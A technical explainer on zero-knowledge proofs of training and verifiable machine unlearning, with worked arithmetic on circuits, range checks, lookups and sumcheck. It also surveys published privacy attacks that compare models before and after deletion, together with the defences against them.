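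An owner may want to remove only part of a record, such as the pixels that show a face in a photo. To allow this, zkUnlearner uses a separate bit for every feature of every record and replaces $x_{i,j}$ with $x_{i,j}\,b_{i,j}$ throughout the gradient formula. If the owner of B removes only the second feature, B's features become 1 and 0, its prediction drops to 1 and its error becomes −9. The gradients are then −3 and 0, and the weights move to 1.3 and 1.

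The first weight moves further than it did when B was complete, because the model must now fit an output of 10 using only the first feature. The formula treats a deleted feature as zero, so if the feature is an income or a blood test result, the model trains on a false value.

For class-level unlearning, zkUnlearner changes the labels. It represents each label as a row of bits. If the classes are dog, fox and cat, the label for dog is 100. The circuit XORs the label with a mask, flipping each bit where the mask has a 1. The mask 110 turns 100 into 010, the label for fox. AND could not do this because it never turns a 0 into a 1.

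Applying the mask 110 a second time changes the label from fox back to dog. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that label changes, unlike deletions, are not permanent. The relabelled record also stays in the training data, so relabelling can correct mistakes but does not meet a deletion request.

### What masking costs

Wang and colleagues measured the extra work from masking by counting constraints, the equations that a proof has to satisfy. Masking added about 1.6% for a linear regression with four features, and 0.17% for a network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs. The increase is small because most of the constraints come from computing the commitments.

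The experiments used Groth16, a SNARK with very short proofs, on a computer with an Intel Core i5 processor and 16 GB of memory. Proving one training step on 50 records took 0.37 seconds for the regression and 0.94 seconds for the network. The proof was 192 bytes long and took 0.2 seconds to check. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so 1,000 steps of the tiny network would take about 16 minutes.

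Groth16 also needs a trusted setup, which took 8.9 seconds. Someone generates the public parameters from secret random values and must then destroy those values, because anyone who kept them could prove false statements. Each new circuit needs a new setup, so hash-list circuits need new setups as their lists grow, while a masked circuit can keep the same setup as long as the dataset doesn't change. The masked circuit loses this advantage with Spartan, which Eisenhofer and colleagues used, because Spartan needs no trusted setup.

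### Zero-knowledge sets

Masking does not show whether the company was allowed to use the records. One way to show this is to check them against a list of authorised records without revealing the list. *Zero Knowledge Sets* (Micali, Rabin and Kilian, 2003) gives a tool for such checks. Someone commits to a set and can then prove whether any given string is in it, while revealing nothing else about the set.

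The construction uses a binary tree with a place for every possible string. A full tree with 128 levels is too large to build, so the committer builds only the branches that lead to strings in the set. Where an empty branch would begin, the committer places a commitment that it can open to any value. If someone asks about an absent string, the committer extends the empty branch down to that string's place and shows a 0 there, which means "absent". It cannot do this for a string in the set, because the commitments along that branch are binding. This gives a direct proof of absence, which is difficult with a hash chain.

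*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) combines zero-knowledge sets with a proof of training for linear and logistic regression. A bank commits to its authorised records, another company trains on its own dataset, and an auditor checks which of the training records are on the bank's list. Each check adds about 20 kilobytes of proofs and 4.5 milliseconds, so a million records would need 20 gigabytes and 75 minutes.

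The trainer commits to the data twice, by column for the proof of training and by record for the lookup. The system does not prove that both commitments contain the same data, a gap Sharma leaves open, so a dishonest trainer could train on one dataset and have the auditor look up records in another.

An authorised list must also change when an owner withdraws permission. *Updatable Zero-Knowledge Sets* (Liskov and Micali, 2003) extends the construction so that an update does not reveal which entry the committer added or removed. Update time should not depend on the size of the set.

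### Comparing the model before and after

Zero knowledge stops the proof from leaking data, but the model's answers can still leak it. Suppose a model predicts the same number for everyone, and full training sets this number to the average of the correct outputs. For the four records in the table it is 5.5, and after exact retraining without B it is 4. Anyone who sees both numbers and knows that there were four records can calculate 4 × 5.5 − 3 × 4 = 10, which is B's output. The attack works even though the retraining was exact and the proof revealed nothing. Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022) note in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* that deleting a record can harm its privacy.

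Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, extend this calculation to linear regression with many features. If $\beta^+$ and $\beta^-$ are the weights before and after retraining, and $x$ holds the features of the deleted record, then

$$C(\beta^+ - \beta^-) = \alpha x$$

The matrix $C$ describes how the features vary together in the training data, and an attacker can estimate it from similar public data. The attacker doesn't know $\alpha$, but a model with a constant term has one feature that always equals 1, which fixes the scale. This gives the attacker a close approximation of the whole record. The attack needs the weights, but anyone who can get exact predictions from a linear model can work them out from a few queries. On a census income task, ordinary membership inference against a single linear model did little better than guessing, so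 the main risk came from the deletion.

For neural networks, attackers usually compare the probabilities that the original and unlearned models give for the same input. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) was the first study of this attack. The attack often beat ordinary membership inference, especially on models that had not overfitted. It also worked when the company deleted a group of records together, so handling requests in batches does not reliably protect privacy.

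The newest attacks also expose people who never asked for a deletion. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) query the models from before and after deletion to sort records into deleted, retained and never used. In one test with SISA on an image classifier, they were right 95.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. In models trained on the CIFAR-10 images, a standard membership attack recognised 80% of the retained records before retraining and 91% afterwards, although these figures do not show how often it wrongly flagged records that the model had never seen. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) also finds that comparing the two models reveals more about the retained records than existing attacks do.

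With language models, an attacker can recover deleted text. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned two models on a collection of documents, then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point with a tenth of the collection removed. Their attacker knows the first half of each deleted passage and tries to reproduce the rest word for word. The method starts from the new model's predictions and shifts them towards words to which the old model gave a higher probability. The table shows the share of passages from the MUSE benchmark that the attacker recovered exactly.

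| Models available to the attacker | Phi-1.5 | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| New model only | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Old model only | 10.1% | 38.4% |
| Both | 22.4% | 43.8% |

Exact unlearning protects the text well against someone who has only the new model, so much depends on whether attackers can still use the old one. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) assumes that they usually cannot, because companies normally take the old model offline as soon as they update it. But Wu and colleagues point out that people keep copies of models with downloadable weights, and that an attacker may have saved the old model's output before the deletion. The hash-list protocol helps such an attacker because it reveals which rounds were deletions, and therefore which two versions to compare.

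Fu and colleagues tested three defences: returning only the predicted label, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and differential privacy. All three weakened the attack but also reduced accuracy, and dropout gave the best balance between protection and accuracy.

Differential privacy, which Bertran and colleagues also recommend, adds random noise during training to limit how much any single record can change the result. The company and its users could include this noise in the agreed training function, so that the proof would cover it. The seed for the noise would then have to stay secret, because an attacker who knew it could recompute the noise and defeat the protection. Eisenhofer and colleagues allow the seed to be among the public settings, which would expose it to attackers.

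## Turning a training step into equations that can be proved

Ordinary training uses fractions, comparisons and exponentials, which the finite field a SNARK uses lacks. Replacing them with additions and multiplications accounts for much of the computation a proof requires.

### One step in whole numbers

For example, suppose a linear regression with two features trains on one record at a time. The current record has the features 1.5 and 0.5 and the correct output 2. The weights are 0.75 and 0.6875, and the learning rate is 1/8. The prediction is 1.46875 and the error is −0.53125, so the step changes the weights to about 0.850 and 0.721.

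Fixed-point encoding multiplies every number by a fixed scale and rounds the result to a whole number. With a scale of 16, the inputs become:

| Quantity | Value | Integer |
|---|---|---|
| Feature $x_1$ | 1.5 | 24 |
| Feature $x_2$ | 0.5 | 8 |
| Correct output $y$ | 2 | 32 |
| Weight $w_1$ | 0.75 | 12 |
| Weight $w_2$ | 0.6875 | 11 |

A finite field of prime size $p$ contains the integers from 0 to $p-1$, and results that leave this range wrap around. This example uses $p$ = 1,000,003, while real systems use primes of about 255 bits. Negative numbers occupy the upper part of the field, so −9 becomes 999,994. *Bionetta* (2025), a technical report from the companies Rarimo and Distributed Lab, follows the same convention.

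Multiplying two encoded numbers applies the scale twice. The two products in the prediction are 24 × 12 = 288 and 8 × 11 = 88, and their sum, 376, has a scale of 256. Dividing by 16 restores the original scale and gives 23 with remainder 8. The prediction is therefore 23, which stands for 1.4375, and the error is 23 − 32 = −9.

For the gradient, the error times each feature gives −216 and −72, again at a scale of 256. The learning rate requires another division by 8, so the company divides by 128 in total:

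$$-216 = 128 \times (-2) + 40, \qquad -72 = 128 \times (-1) + 56$$

The weights rise by 2 and 1, to 14 and 12, which represent 0.875 and 0.75. These values differ noticeably from the exact results because a scale of 16 is coarse and this division always rounds down.

Real systems use finer scales. *NanoZK* (2026), which produces proofs for language models' answers, uses 9 to 15 binary digits after the point, depending on the operation. Farooqi, Ghazi and Anwar, in *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Simple Models*, use a scale of one million and warn that gradients too small for this scale round to zero, which may stall training. Because rounding can affect training, the rounding rule has to be part of the agreed training function. Production training uses floating-point arithmetic on graphics processors, which follows different rounding rules.

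### Writing the constraints

Eisenhofer and colleagues use a rank-1 constraint system (R1CS), in which every constraint says that one weighted sum times another equals a third. If the vector $z$ lists the number 1 and all the public and private values, the whole system is

$$(Az) \circ (Bz) = Cz$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry, and each row of the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ describes one constraint. With $q$ and $r$ for the quotient and remainder in the prediction, $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the remainders in the updates, and $w_1'$ and $w_2'$ for the new weights, the arithmetic of the training step takes four constraints:

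$$x_1 \cdot w_1 = t$$
$$x_2 \cdot w_2 = 16q + r - t$$
$$x_1 \cdot (q - y) = 128(w_1 - w_1') + s_1$$
$$x_2 \cdot (q - y) = 128(w_2 - w_2') + s_2$$

In the third constraint, for instance, 24 × (−9) equals 128 × (12 − 14) + 40.

Additions and multiplications by public constants need no constraints of their own, because they fit inside the weighted sums. *Bionetta* requires a model's weights to be public and builds them into the circuit as constants, so its proofs of the model's answers need no constraints for multiplying by the weights. This does not work for a proof of training, where the weights are secret and change at every step.

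### What rescaling costs

A dishonest company can satisfy these four constraints without training on the record. It enters $q$ = 32 and $r$ = −136, which also give 376. The prediction then equals the correct output, so the error is zero and the weights do not change.

To prevent this, the circuit has to check that $r$ lies between 0 and 15. But even then the company could enter $r$ = 7 and $q$ = 312,524, because 16 × 312,524 + 7 wraps around to 376. The circuit therefore has to limit the quotient as well as the remainder.

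A simple range check splits the number into bits. A number from 0 to 15 is a sum of four bits, each multiplied by a power of two, and the constraint $b(b-1) = 0$ forces a bit $b$ to be 0 or 1. Checking $r$ takes four such constraints, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ take seven each. If the company keeps predictions and weights between −8 and 8, then $q$, $w_1'$ and $w_2'$ take eight each. That makes 42 constraints for range checks and four for the arithmetic, assuming the features, the correct output and the old weights have already passed their own checks.

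Postponing the rescaling helps only a little. If the company leaves the prediction at a scale of 256, it avoids the 12 constraints for $q$ and $r$, but the later remainders grow by four bits each, so the total falls by four constraints. If it never rescaled the weights, their scale would grow by 11 bits per step and fill a 255-bit field after about 23 steps.

A low constraint count can mean that checks are missing. Farooqi and colleagues report just over 60 constraints for a training step on 32 records. They rescale with the rule $z \cdot S = x \cdot y$, where $S$ is the scale, which has no term for a remainder. In the example, the rule would be $16z = 376$, and the only solution in the field is $z$ = 500,025. An honest company that entered the rounded value 23 would fail the check.

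*Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) finds that the code library circomlib-ml also omits checks needed for soundness. Wang and colleagues built zkUnlearner's circuits with this library, so a secure version might need more constraints than they measured.

Other circuits have more checks than they need. In 13 circuits that prove the outputs of neural networks, Xue and colleagues found that on average a quarter of the constraints, and at most 48.7%, were checks already implied by the rest of the circuit. Removing them cut proving time by a third on average. Two checks can each be redundant only while the other remains, so it may not be safe to remove both. Given $x + y = 10$, a check that $x$ lies between 0 and 10 implies the same for $y$, and vice versa, but if both checks are removed, neither number has a limit.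 Training circuits repeat the same operations at every step, so they may contain similar redundancy, although Xue and colleagues did not test any.

### ReLU and sigmoid

Neural networks need a nonlinear function between their layers. One of the simplest is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. An ordinary processor does this in a single instruction, but a finite field has no built-in order, and the elements in its upper part represent negative numbers only by convention. The circuit has to split the number into bits, read the sign from the top bit, and multiply the number by 0 or 1 accordingly. For a field with $b$-bit numbers, *Bionetta* counts $b + 1$ constraints, or 255 for a 254-bit field. A circuit needs fewer if it has already limited the number to a narrower range. Training also uses the derivative of ReLU, for which the circuit can reuse the sign bit.

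Logistic regression and some neural networks use the sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns any number into a probability. Since the field has no exponentials, Eisenhofer and colleagues replace the sigmoid with a third-degree polynomial. The simplest such approximation is the Taylor polynomial:

$$\sigma(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{x}{4} - \tfrac{x^3}{48}$$

The polynomial approximation to the sigmoid gives 0.729 at $x$ = 1, close to the true value of 0.731, but at $x$ = 4 it gives 0.167 instead of 0.982. Polynomials fitted to a wider range are more accurate far from zero and slightly less accurate near it. The proof covers training with whichever polynomial the parties choose, not with the sigmoid itself.

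Polynomials consist only of additions and multiplications, but each multiplication raises the scale, so the circuit then has to rescale the result. For this reason *Bionetta* prefers ReLU to polynomials in deep networks. ReLU already requires the circuit to split the number into bits to find its sign, so the circuit can rescale it by dropping the lowest bits, with no extra work.

### Lookup tables

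A lookup argument proves that every entry of a committed list appears in a public table, as *Certified but Private* (2026) explains. With a table of the numbers from 0 to 127, one lookup can replace the seven bit constraints for $s_1$. Tables can also hold input-output pairs, so the prover can prove a sigmoid by showing that $(x, \sigma(x))$ is in the table, without computing an exponential in the circuit. At 16 bits of precision, such a table has 65,536 rows.

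One efficient method, which *Bionetta* adopts, counts how often the prover uses each entry. If the looked-up values are $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and the prover uses table entry $t_i$ exactly $\mu_i$ times, then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{X + z_j} = \sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{X + t_i}$$

For the values 3, 5 and 3, both sides are $2/(X+3) + 1/(X+5)$. A value outside the table would add a term on the left with no match on the right. The prover fixes the values and counts before learning the random $X$ at which to evaluate both sides. If the two formulas differ, they will almost certainly differ at that point too.

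This takes roughly one constraint per lookup and one per table entry, so it saves constraints only when the circuit uses the tables often. The training step above needs six lookups in place of 42 bit constraints, but the tables for its 4-, 7- and 8-bit ranges have 400 entries in total, so a single step takes fewer constraints with bits. Over 300 steps, bits take 12,600 constraints and lookups take about 2,200.

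Lookups also help with ReLU. *Bionetta* checks eight bits at a time, which reduces one ReLU from about 254 constraints to about 32, plus the shared table. Many other systems for machine learning replace R1CS with PLONKish circuits, which arrange values in a grid and support lookups directly, although additions then also take up space. *Range-Arithmetic* (2025) avoids both tables and full bit circuits with separate range proofs for rounding and ReLU.

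### Why hashing can cost more than training

The circuit also has to hash the records to tie them to the commitment. Common hash functions such as SHA-256 operate on individual bits, and a single call takes tens of thousands of constraints. Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore chose Poseidon, a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs that works directly with field elements. It repeatedly raises them to the fifth power and mixes the results. Each fifth power takes three multiplications ($x^2$, $x^4$ and $x^5$), and a common version of Poseidon for hashing two values computes 81 fifth powers, so each call takes 243 constraints.

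In the protocol of Eisenhofer and colleagues, hashing a record takes one call to the hash function for the identifier, two for each feature and two for the correct output. A record with two features needs seven calls, or about 1,700 constraints, compared with 46 for training on it once. But the company hashes each record only once in a proof of training, however many epochs it trains for. In this example, training would need about as many constraints as hashing after 37 epochs.

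This helps explain why commitments accounted for most of the computation in Wang and colleagues' tests of single training steps. The hash function and arithmetic precision also affect that share.

Large models have the same problem with their weights. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) proves training one batch at a time and then has to hash the final weights inside a proof, so that later audits refer to the same model. *Artemis* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) found that in proofs of models' answers, checking that the weights matched the commitment took more than 90% of the prover's time for some models.

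Their solution replaces the hash with a commitment to a polynomial whose coefficients are the weights. After the prover has fixed the weights inside the circuit, it receives a random point $\beta$, and the circuit computes

$$w_0 + \beta\,(w_1 + \beta\,(w_2 + \cdots))$$

Evaluating the polynomial at $\beta$ inside the circuit takes one multiplication per weight instead of a hash. Outside the circuit, the prover shows that the committed polynomial has the same value at $\beta$. Two different polynomials with a million coefficients agree at fewer than a million of the roughly $2^{254}$ possible points, so a match means the weights are almost certainly the same. A random mask keeps the value secret. For VGG, an image classifier, this method reduced the overhead of checking the commitment from 11.5 times to 1.1 times.

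An unlearning protocol could commit to its model and stored state this way. The deletion list would be harder to convert, because owners check their records against its hash chain.

### Measured costs of proving training

Eisenhofer and colleagues took these measurements on a server with two Intel Xeon Gold 5320 processors and 256 GB of memory. They generated 100 artificial records with ten features each and trained for three epochs on one record at a time, for a total of 300 training steps. The deletion list was empty. The neural networks had one hidden layer and used the polynomial in place of the sigmoid.

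| Model | Constraints | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 8,056,887 | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Logistic regression | 9,048,909 | 5 min 8 s | 1 min 45 s |
| Network, 2 hidden neurons | 21,867,010 | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 34 s |
| Network, 4 hidden neurons | 42,030,731 | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

The larger network has only about 50 weights. Doubling the hidden neurons from two to four nearly doubled the number of constraints but made proving take two and a half times as long.

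Linear regression took about 27,000 constraints per training step, far more than the 46 in the example. Part of the difference comes from having ten features instead of two, and part from hashing. But at 243 constraints per call, hashing the new records would account for only about 560,000 of the eight million constraints. Most of the rest is probably arithmetic at higher precision. Switching from linear to logistic regression added about 3,300 constraints for each use of a polynomial that needs only a few multiplications, which supports this explanation.

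Eisenhofer and colleagues also trained linear regressions on seven public benchmark datasets. The smallest had 100 records with six features and took 2 minutes 22 seconds to prove. The largest, Monk3, had 554 records with six features and took 13 minutes 36 seconds to prove and 4 minutes 32 seconds to verify. They kept a fifth of each dataset for testing, and the constraint counts suggest that the proof for Monk3 covered only the remaining 443 or so records.

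Proving time grew roughly in proportion to the amount of data. If this continued, proving three epochs on a million records with ten features would take about a month, and the prover would need far more memory. Systems built for deep networks reduce the time and memory needed by using proofs that follow the network's structure.

### Measured costs of proving unlearning

Eisenhofer and colleagues then deleted ten of the 100 artificial records from the linear regression. For optimization-based unlearning, they ran gradient descent backwards on those ten records for three epochs.

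| Method | Constraints | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 8,102,288 | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Amnesiac | 616,005 | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Optimization-based | 919,456 | 53 s | 20 s |

Retraining on the remaining 90 records took slightly more constraints than training on all 100, probably because a circuit has a fixed size and must work whichever ten records the company removes.

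Hashing adds constraints to amnesiac unlearning, which would otherwise be expected to need the fewest. The method only subtracts the stored changes for the deleted records, 30 in this test, and subtraction adds no constraints. But the circuit also has to check those changes against the commitment, which covers the entire state, so it hashes all 300 stored changes. Optimization-based unlearning has no stored changes to hash.

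The amnesiac circuit still has a third fewer constraints, but it took 2.6 times as long to prove. Eisenhofer and colleagues attribute this to the number of non-zero entries in the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$. The constraint $x_1 \cdot w_1 = t$ has three such entries, one in each matrix, while a constraint with long sums has many more. Sums add no constraints, but the prover has to process every term in them.

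The amnesiac circuit has 12,248,390 non-zero entries, about 20 per constraint. The optimization-based circuit has 37% fewer, at 7,660,455, or about eight per constraint. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe it as 63% more sparse, but it actually has 63% as many entries as the amnesiac circuit. Hashing probably accounts for much of the density, because Poseidon mixes its values through long sums. Density may not fully explain the difference in time, since the difference in entries is smaller.

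Longer training would widen the gap, because ten times as many epochs would mean ten times as many stored changes to hash. The computation needed for optimization-based unlearning does not depend on the length of the original training.

### Less work for the verifier, more for the prover

A verifier does not have to check millions of constraints one by one. In Groth16, the prover treats the left, right and output values of the constraints as points on three polynomials, $L$, $R$ and $O$. All the constraints hold exactly when some polynomial $h$ satisfies

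$$L(X)\,R(X) - O(X) = h(X)\,t(X)$$

where $t$ is a fixed polynomial that is zero at each constraint's point. If even one constraint fails, no such $h$ exists, and a test at a secret random point will almost certainly reveal this. The trusted setup supplies that point in encrypted form.

Spartan also tests polynomials at random points. The test requires evaluating the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ at a random point, which takes time proportional to their number of non-zero entries. The verifier does this work in the variant that Eisenhofer and colleagues used for the tables above. In the other variant, the prover does it and proves the result, so the verifier only has to process the matrices once per circuit, to obtain a commitment to them.

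For the linear regression, moving this work to the prover added about 29 minutes to the proving time and saved each verifier about a minute and a half per proof. The first variant therefore takes less work overall if a single auditor checks the proofs. But if 1,000 users each check a proof, they need almost 27 hours of computing in total with the first variant and, after preparation, less than 17 minutes with the second.

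A user must generate six proofs from the same circuit to recover the eight minutes of preparation, but hash-list circuits change as the lists grow. The company could build circuits with room for longer lists, but it would then have to prove the unused space in every round.

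## Proofs of training for neural networks and language models

The largest network that Eisenhofer and colleagues tested had about 50 weights. Systems designed for neural networks have proved training steps for models with millions of weights, and fine-tuning steps for language models with billions. Nearly all of these systems address only training, but a company can also use a proof of training to prove unlearning.

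### Retraining with a proof

A proof of training shows that a committed model came from a committed dataset by an agreed training procedure. Wang and colleagues explain that, for exact unlearning, the company retrains the model on the retained set and makes a new proof for that run. In the example with one weight, the original proof would show that training on A, B, C and D gives 5, and the new proof would show that training on A, C and D gives 4.

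These two proofs do not show that the company left out the right record. If it had dropped C instead of B, it could also have proved that run. The company must therefore also prove that the new dataset is the old one minus the forget set, using hash lists or a mask. For large networks this adds little computation, since hashing a record once takes far less than training on it.

A proof of the whole run has to establish that:

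- every batch contains only records from the committed dataset;
- the gradients and updates follow the agreed procedure;
- each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced;
- the run starts from weights that the deleted records never influenced, and not from the old model.

The time needed to prove a training run is roughly the number of steps times the time needed to prove one step. At a minute per step, a run of 10,000 steps takes about a week to prove, and each new round of deletions takes another week.

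### Checking a matrix product with sumcheck

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication. To process a batch, a layer multiplies its input, a matrix with one row per record, by its weight matrix. Backpropagation, which computes the gradients layer by layer from the output back to the input, requires two more products of similar size for each layer.

Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications. In R1CS, each would need its own constraint, making the circuit more than 1,600 times as large as the largest one that Eisenhofer and colleagues tested. The sumcheck protocol avoids these constraints by checking the product at a random point.

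Suppose a batch $X$ has two records with two features each, a layer has the weights $W$, and the company claims that the product is $Y$:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 7 \\ 10 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The company first turns each matrix into a polynomial. If the rows and columns have the numbers 0 and 1, there is exactly one polynomial that takes the right value at all four positions and contains no squares. This is the matrix's multilinear extension:

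$$\tilde X(i,k) = 1 + 2i + k - 3ik$$
$$\tilde W(k,j) = 2 + 2k - j$$
$$\tilde Y(i,j) = 10 - 3j - ij$$

For example, $\tilde X(1,0) = 3$, the entry in the lower left of $X$. But the polynomials also have values at points that correspond to no entry, such as $\tilde X(5,4) = -45$. If $Y$ is the correct product, then

$$\tilde Y(i,j) = \sum_{k \in \{0,1\}} \tilde X(i,k)\,\tilde W(k,j)$$

for every $i$ and $j$ in the field, not just for 0 and 1. After the company has committed to the three polynomials, the check goes as follows:

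1. The verifier picks random values for $i$ and $j$, say 5 and 3. The company answers that $\tilde Y(5,3) = -14$.
2. The company sends the polynomial inside the sum, in which only $k$ is still open: $g(k) = (11 - 14k)(2k - 1) = -28k^2 + 36k - 11$.
3. The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = -11 - 3 = -14$.
4. The verifier picks a random $k$, say 4, and computes $g(4) = -315$.
5. The company opens its commitments at the chosen points, which confirms $\tilde Y(5,3) = -14$ and gives $\tilde X(5,4) = -45$ and $\tilde W(4,3) = 7$. The verifier checks that $-45 \times 7 = -315$.

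Now suppose the company writes 8 instead of 7 in $Y$. The polynomial for $Y$ becomes $10 - 2j - 2ij$, which equals −26 at the point (5, 3). The wrong entry changes the polynomial's value at almost every point, because the difference, $(1-i)j$, is zero only if $i = 1$ or $j = 0$.

The true $g$ adds up to −14, so the company has to send a false one that adds up to −26, such as $-28k^2 + 36k - 17$. At $k = 4$ this gives −321, but the commitments give −315. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so in a field with about $2^{255}$ elements the company has practically no chance of passing the check.

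For larger matrices, the protocol writes each row and column number in binary and handles one bit of $k$ per round. With 4,096 columns, this takes 12 rounds, and the company sends one quadratic polynomial in each. To make the proof, the company has to process the roughly 50 million entries of the three matrices, but it doesn't need a separate constraint for each of the 69 billion multiplications.

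Two changes turn this exchange into a zero-knowledge SNARK. First, the company computes the verifier's random numbers itself by hashing everything it has sent so far, so it no longer needs answers from the verifier. Second, because $g$ reveals something about the data and the weights, the company uses commitments to hide the values of $g$.

### From one product to a whole network

The check leaves the verifier with one value of $\tilde X$ and one of $\tilde W$ to confirm. The company has committed to the weights in $W$. In a deeper layer, however, $X$ is the output of the previous layer, so the claim about $\tilde X$ can start another sumcheck. The GKR protocol (named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum) works back from the output to the input in this way, so the company doesn't need to commit to the values in between.

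ReLU interrupts this chain because it is not a polynomial. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, deal with it by having the company commit to two extra values for each input $Z$ of a ReLU: its absolute value $Z'$ and a bit $S$ that is 1 if $Z$ is positive. If $A$ is the output of the ReLU, and $G_A$ and $G_Z$ are the gradients with respect to $A$ and $Z$, then

$$Z = Z'(2S - 1), \qquad A = Z'S, \qquad G_Z = G_A S$$

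For $Z = -3$, the company commits to $Z' = 3$ and $S = 0$, so the output and the gradient are 0. The proof must also show that $Z'$ is not negative, since otherwise $Z' = -3$ and $S = 1$ would satisfy the equations and give an output of −3. The proof combines the three equations into one using a random number from the verifier.

With these commitments in place, the company no longer has to prove the layers in order. Sun and colleagues use this to stack matrices of the same shape from different layers and training steps and prove all their products together. The verifier picks a random factor $\rho_n$ for each of the $N$ products and checks only the weighted sum:

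$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n \tilde Y_n(i,j) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n \sum_k \tilde X_n(i,k)\,\tilde W_n(k,j)$$

A false product changes this sum unless another error cancels it, which is extremely unlikely because the factors are random. A few more rounds of sumcheck reduce the stack to a single product. Stacking 1,000 products adds only about ten rounds, but the company has to keep the values from every step in the stack until it has made the proof.

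### Folding many steps into one proof

If the company instead proves each step separately, a run of 10,000 steps produces 10,000 proofs. If each proof is one megabyte and takes a tenth of a second to check, a user would have to download 10 gigabytes, and checking it all would take about 17 minutes.

Recursive composition merges these proofs into one. Checking a proof is a computation, so the company can include it in the circuit for the next step. The proof for step $t$ then shows that the company knows a valid proof for the first $t-1$ steps, ending at committed weights, and that one more correct step leads from those weights to the new ones.

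In the example with four records, the first proof covers the weight's change from 0 to 2. The second proof shows that the first is valid and that record B moves the weight from 2 to 6. The fourth proof covers the whole run from 0 to 5, so the verifier can ignore the other three. Balan and colleagues suggested this technique, which is called incrementally verifiable computation.

Each step can pass on the dataset commitment and the step number along with the weights, so the company cannot switch datasets halfway through the run or skip a step.

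Recursion works only if proofs are quick to check, because each step's circuit has to include the check. Proofs from the Spartan variant that Eisenhofer and colleagues used for most of their tests would be too slow to check.

A chain of proofs must be built in order because each proof depends on the one before it. Merging proofs in pairs, then merging the results in pairs until one proof remains, lets different machines prove different steps at the same time. This process combines 10,000 proofs into one in 14 rounds.

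### Image classifiers with ten million weights

Proofs of training started with much simpler models. Garg and co-authors built a system for logistic regression in 2023. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) still described practical systems as limited to such simple tasks in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. They added that companies are unlikely to outsource the training of models this simple.

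Sun and colleagues had already gone further with zkDL, which used a graphics processor to prove a training step for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights in less than a second. Each step used a batch of 64 CIFAR-10 images. At that speed, proving one pass through the 50,000 training images would take less than 15 minutes.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* presents ZkAudit, which covers more of the training run. The company publishes a hash of every record, takes the order of the records from a public source of randomness, and then proves the training one batch at a time. It can start from a public pre-trained model and freeze some of the layers. For the frozen layers, it has to prove only the forward pass, which computes the model's output, and not any updates.

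Proving time depends heavily on numerical precision. For MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier, a training step on one image took 47.5 seconds to prove with a scale of $2^{12}$ and 328 seconds with a scale of $2^{15}$. Each extra binary digit of precision nearly doubled the time because it doubled the size of the lookup tables.

The rounding rule made a difference too. ZkAudit rounds to the nearest whole number, with the constraint

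$$2a + c = 2c\,b + r, \qquad 0 \le r < 2c$$

for dividing $a$ by $c$. In the earlier regression example, 376 divided by 16 would give 24 instead of 23. Compared with ordinary integer division, this rule improved accuracy by up to 11%.

Checking a ZkAudit proof takes about 10 milliseconds, but the system does not merge the proofs, so the verifier's work grows with the length of the training run. The estimated cost of auditing a model on rented cloud machines was as low as $10 for a small recommender system and $108 for an image classifier.

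Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) introduced Kaizen, which combines sumcheck with recursion, in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. After every step, the company can publish a commitment to the current weights with a proof that covers all the training so far. It does not have to decide in advance how many steps to train for, which suits a model that keeps changing as users add and delete records.

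Kaizen was tested on a version of the image classifier VGG-11 with 10 million weights, less than a tenth of the usual number. The proof was 1.36 megabytes and took 103 milliseconds to check, however long the training run. But proving each training step on 16 images took 22 minutes, which was still 43 times faster than with general-purpose recursion. At that rate, proving one pass through 50,000 images would take 48 days.

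zkDL and Kaizen handled networks with about the same number of weights, but per image Kaizen took several thousand times as long. Recursion may explain part of this gap. The number of weights also says little about the amount of arithmetic, because a convolutional network such as VGG-11 applies each weight at many positions in an image.

### Recurrent networks and training with noise

*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) reduced the proving time and proof size for a different type of model. Li and Fan tested it on Mini-Char-RNN, a recurrent network with 12 million weights. A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and uses the same weights at every position. A proof of training has to follow the gradients back through all the positions.

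SUMMER uses sumcheck for the matrix products, lookup tables for the nonlinear functions and Merkle trees for folding the steps together. One step took 70.1 seconds to prove, 8.5 times faster than with the standard recursive method Li and Fan used for comparison. The final proof is 165 kilobytes and takes 20 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of steps. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would still take about eight days to prove.

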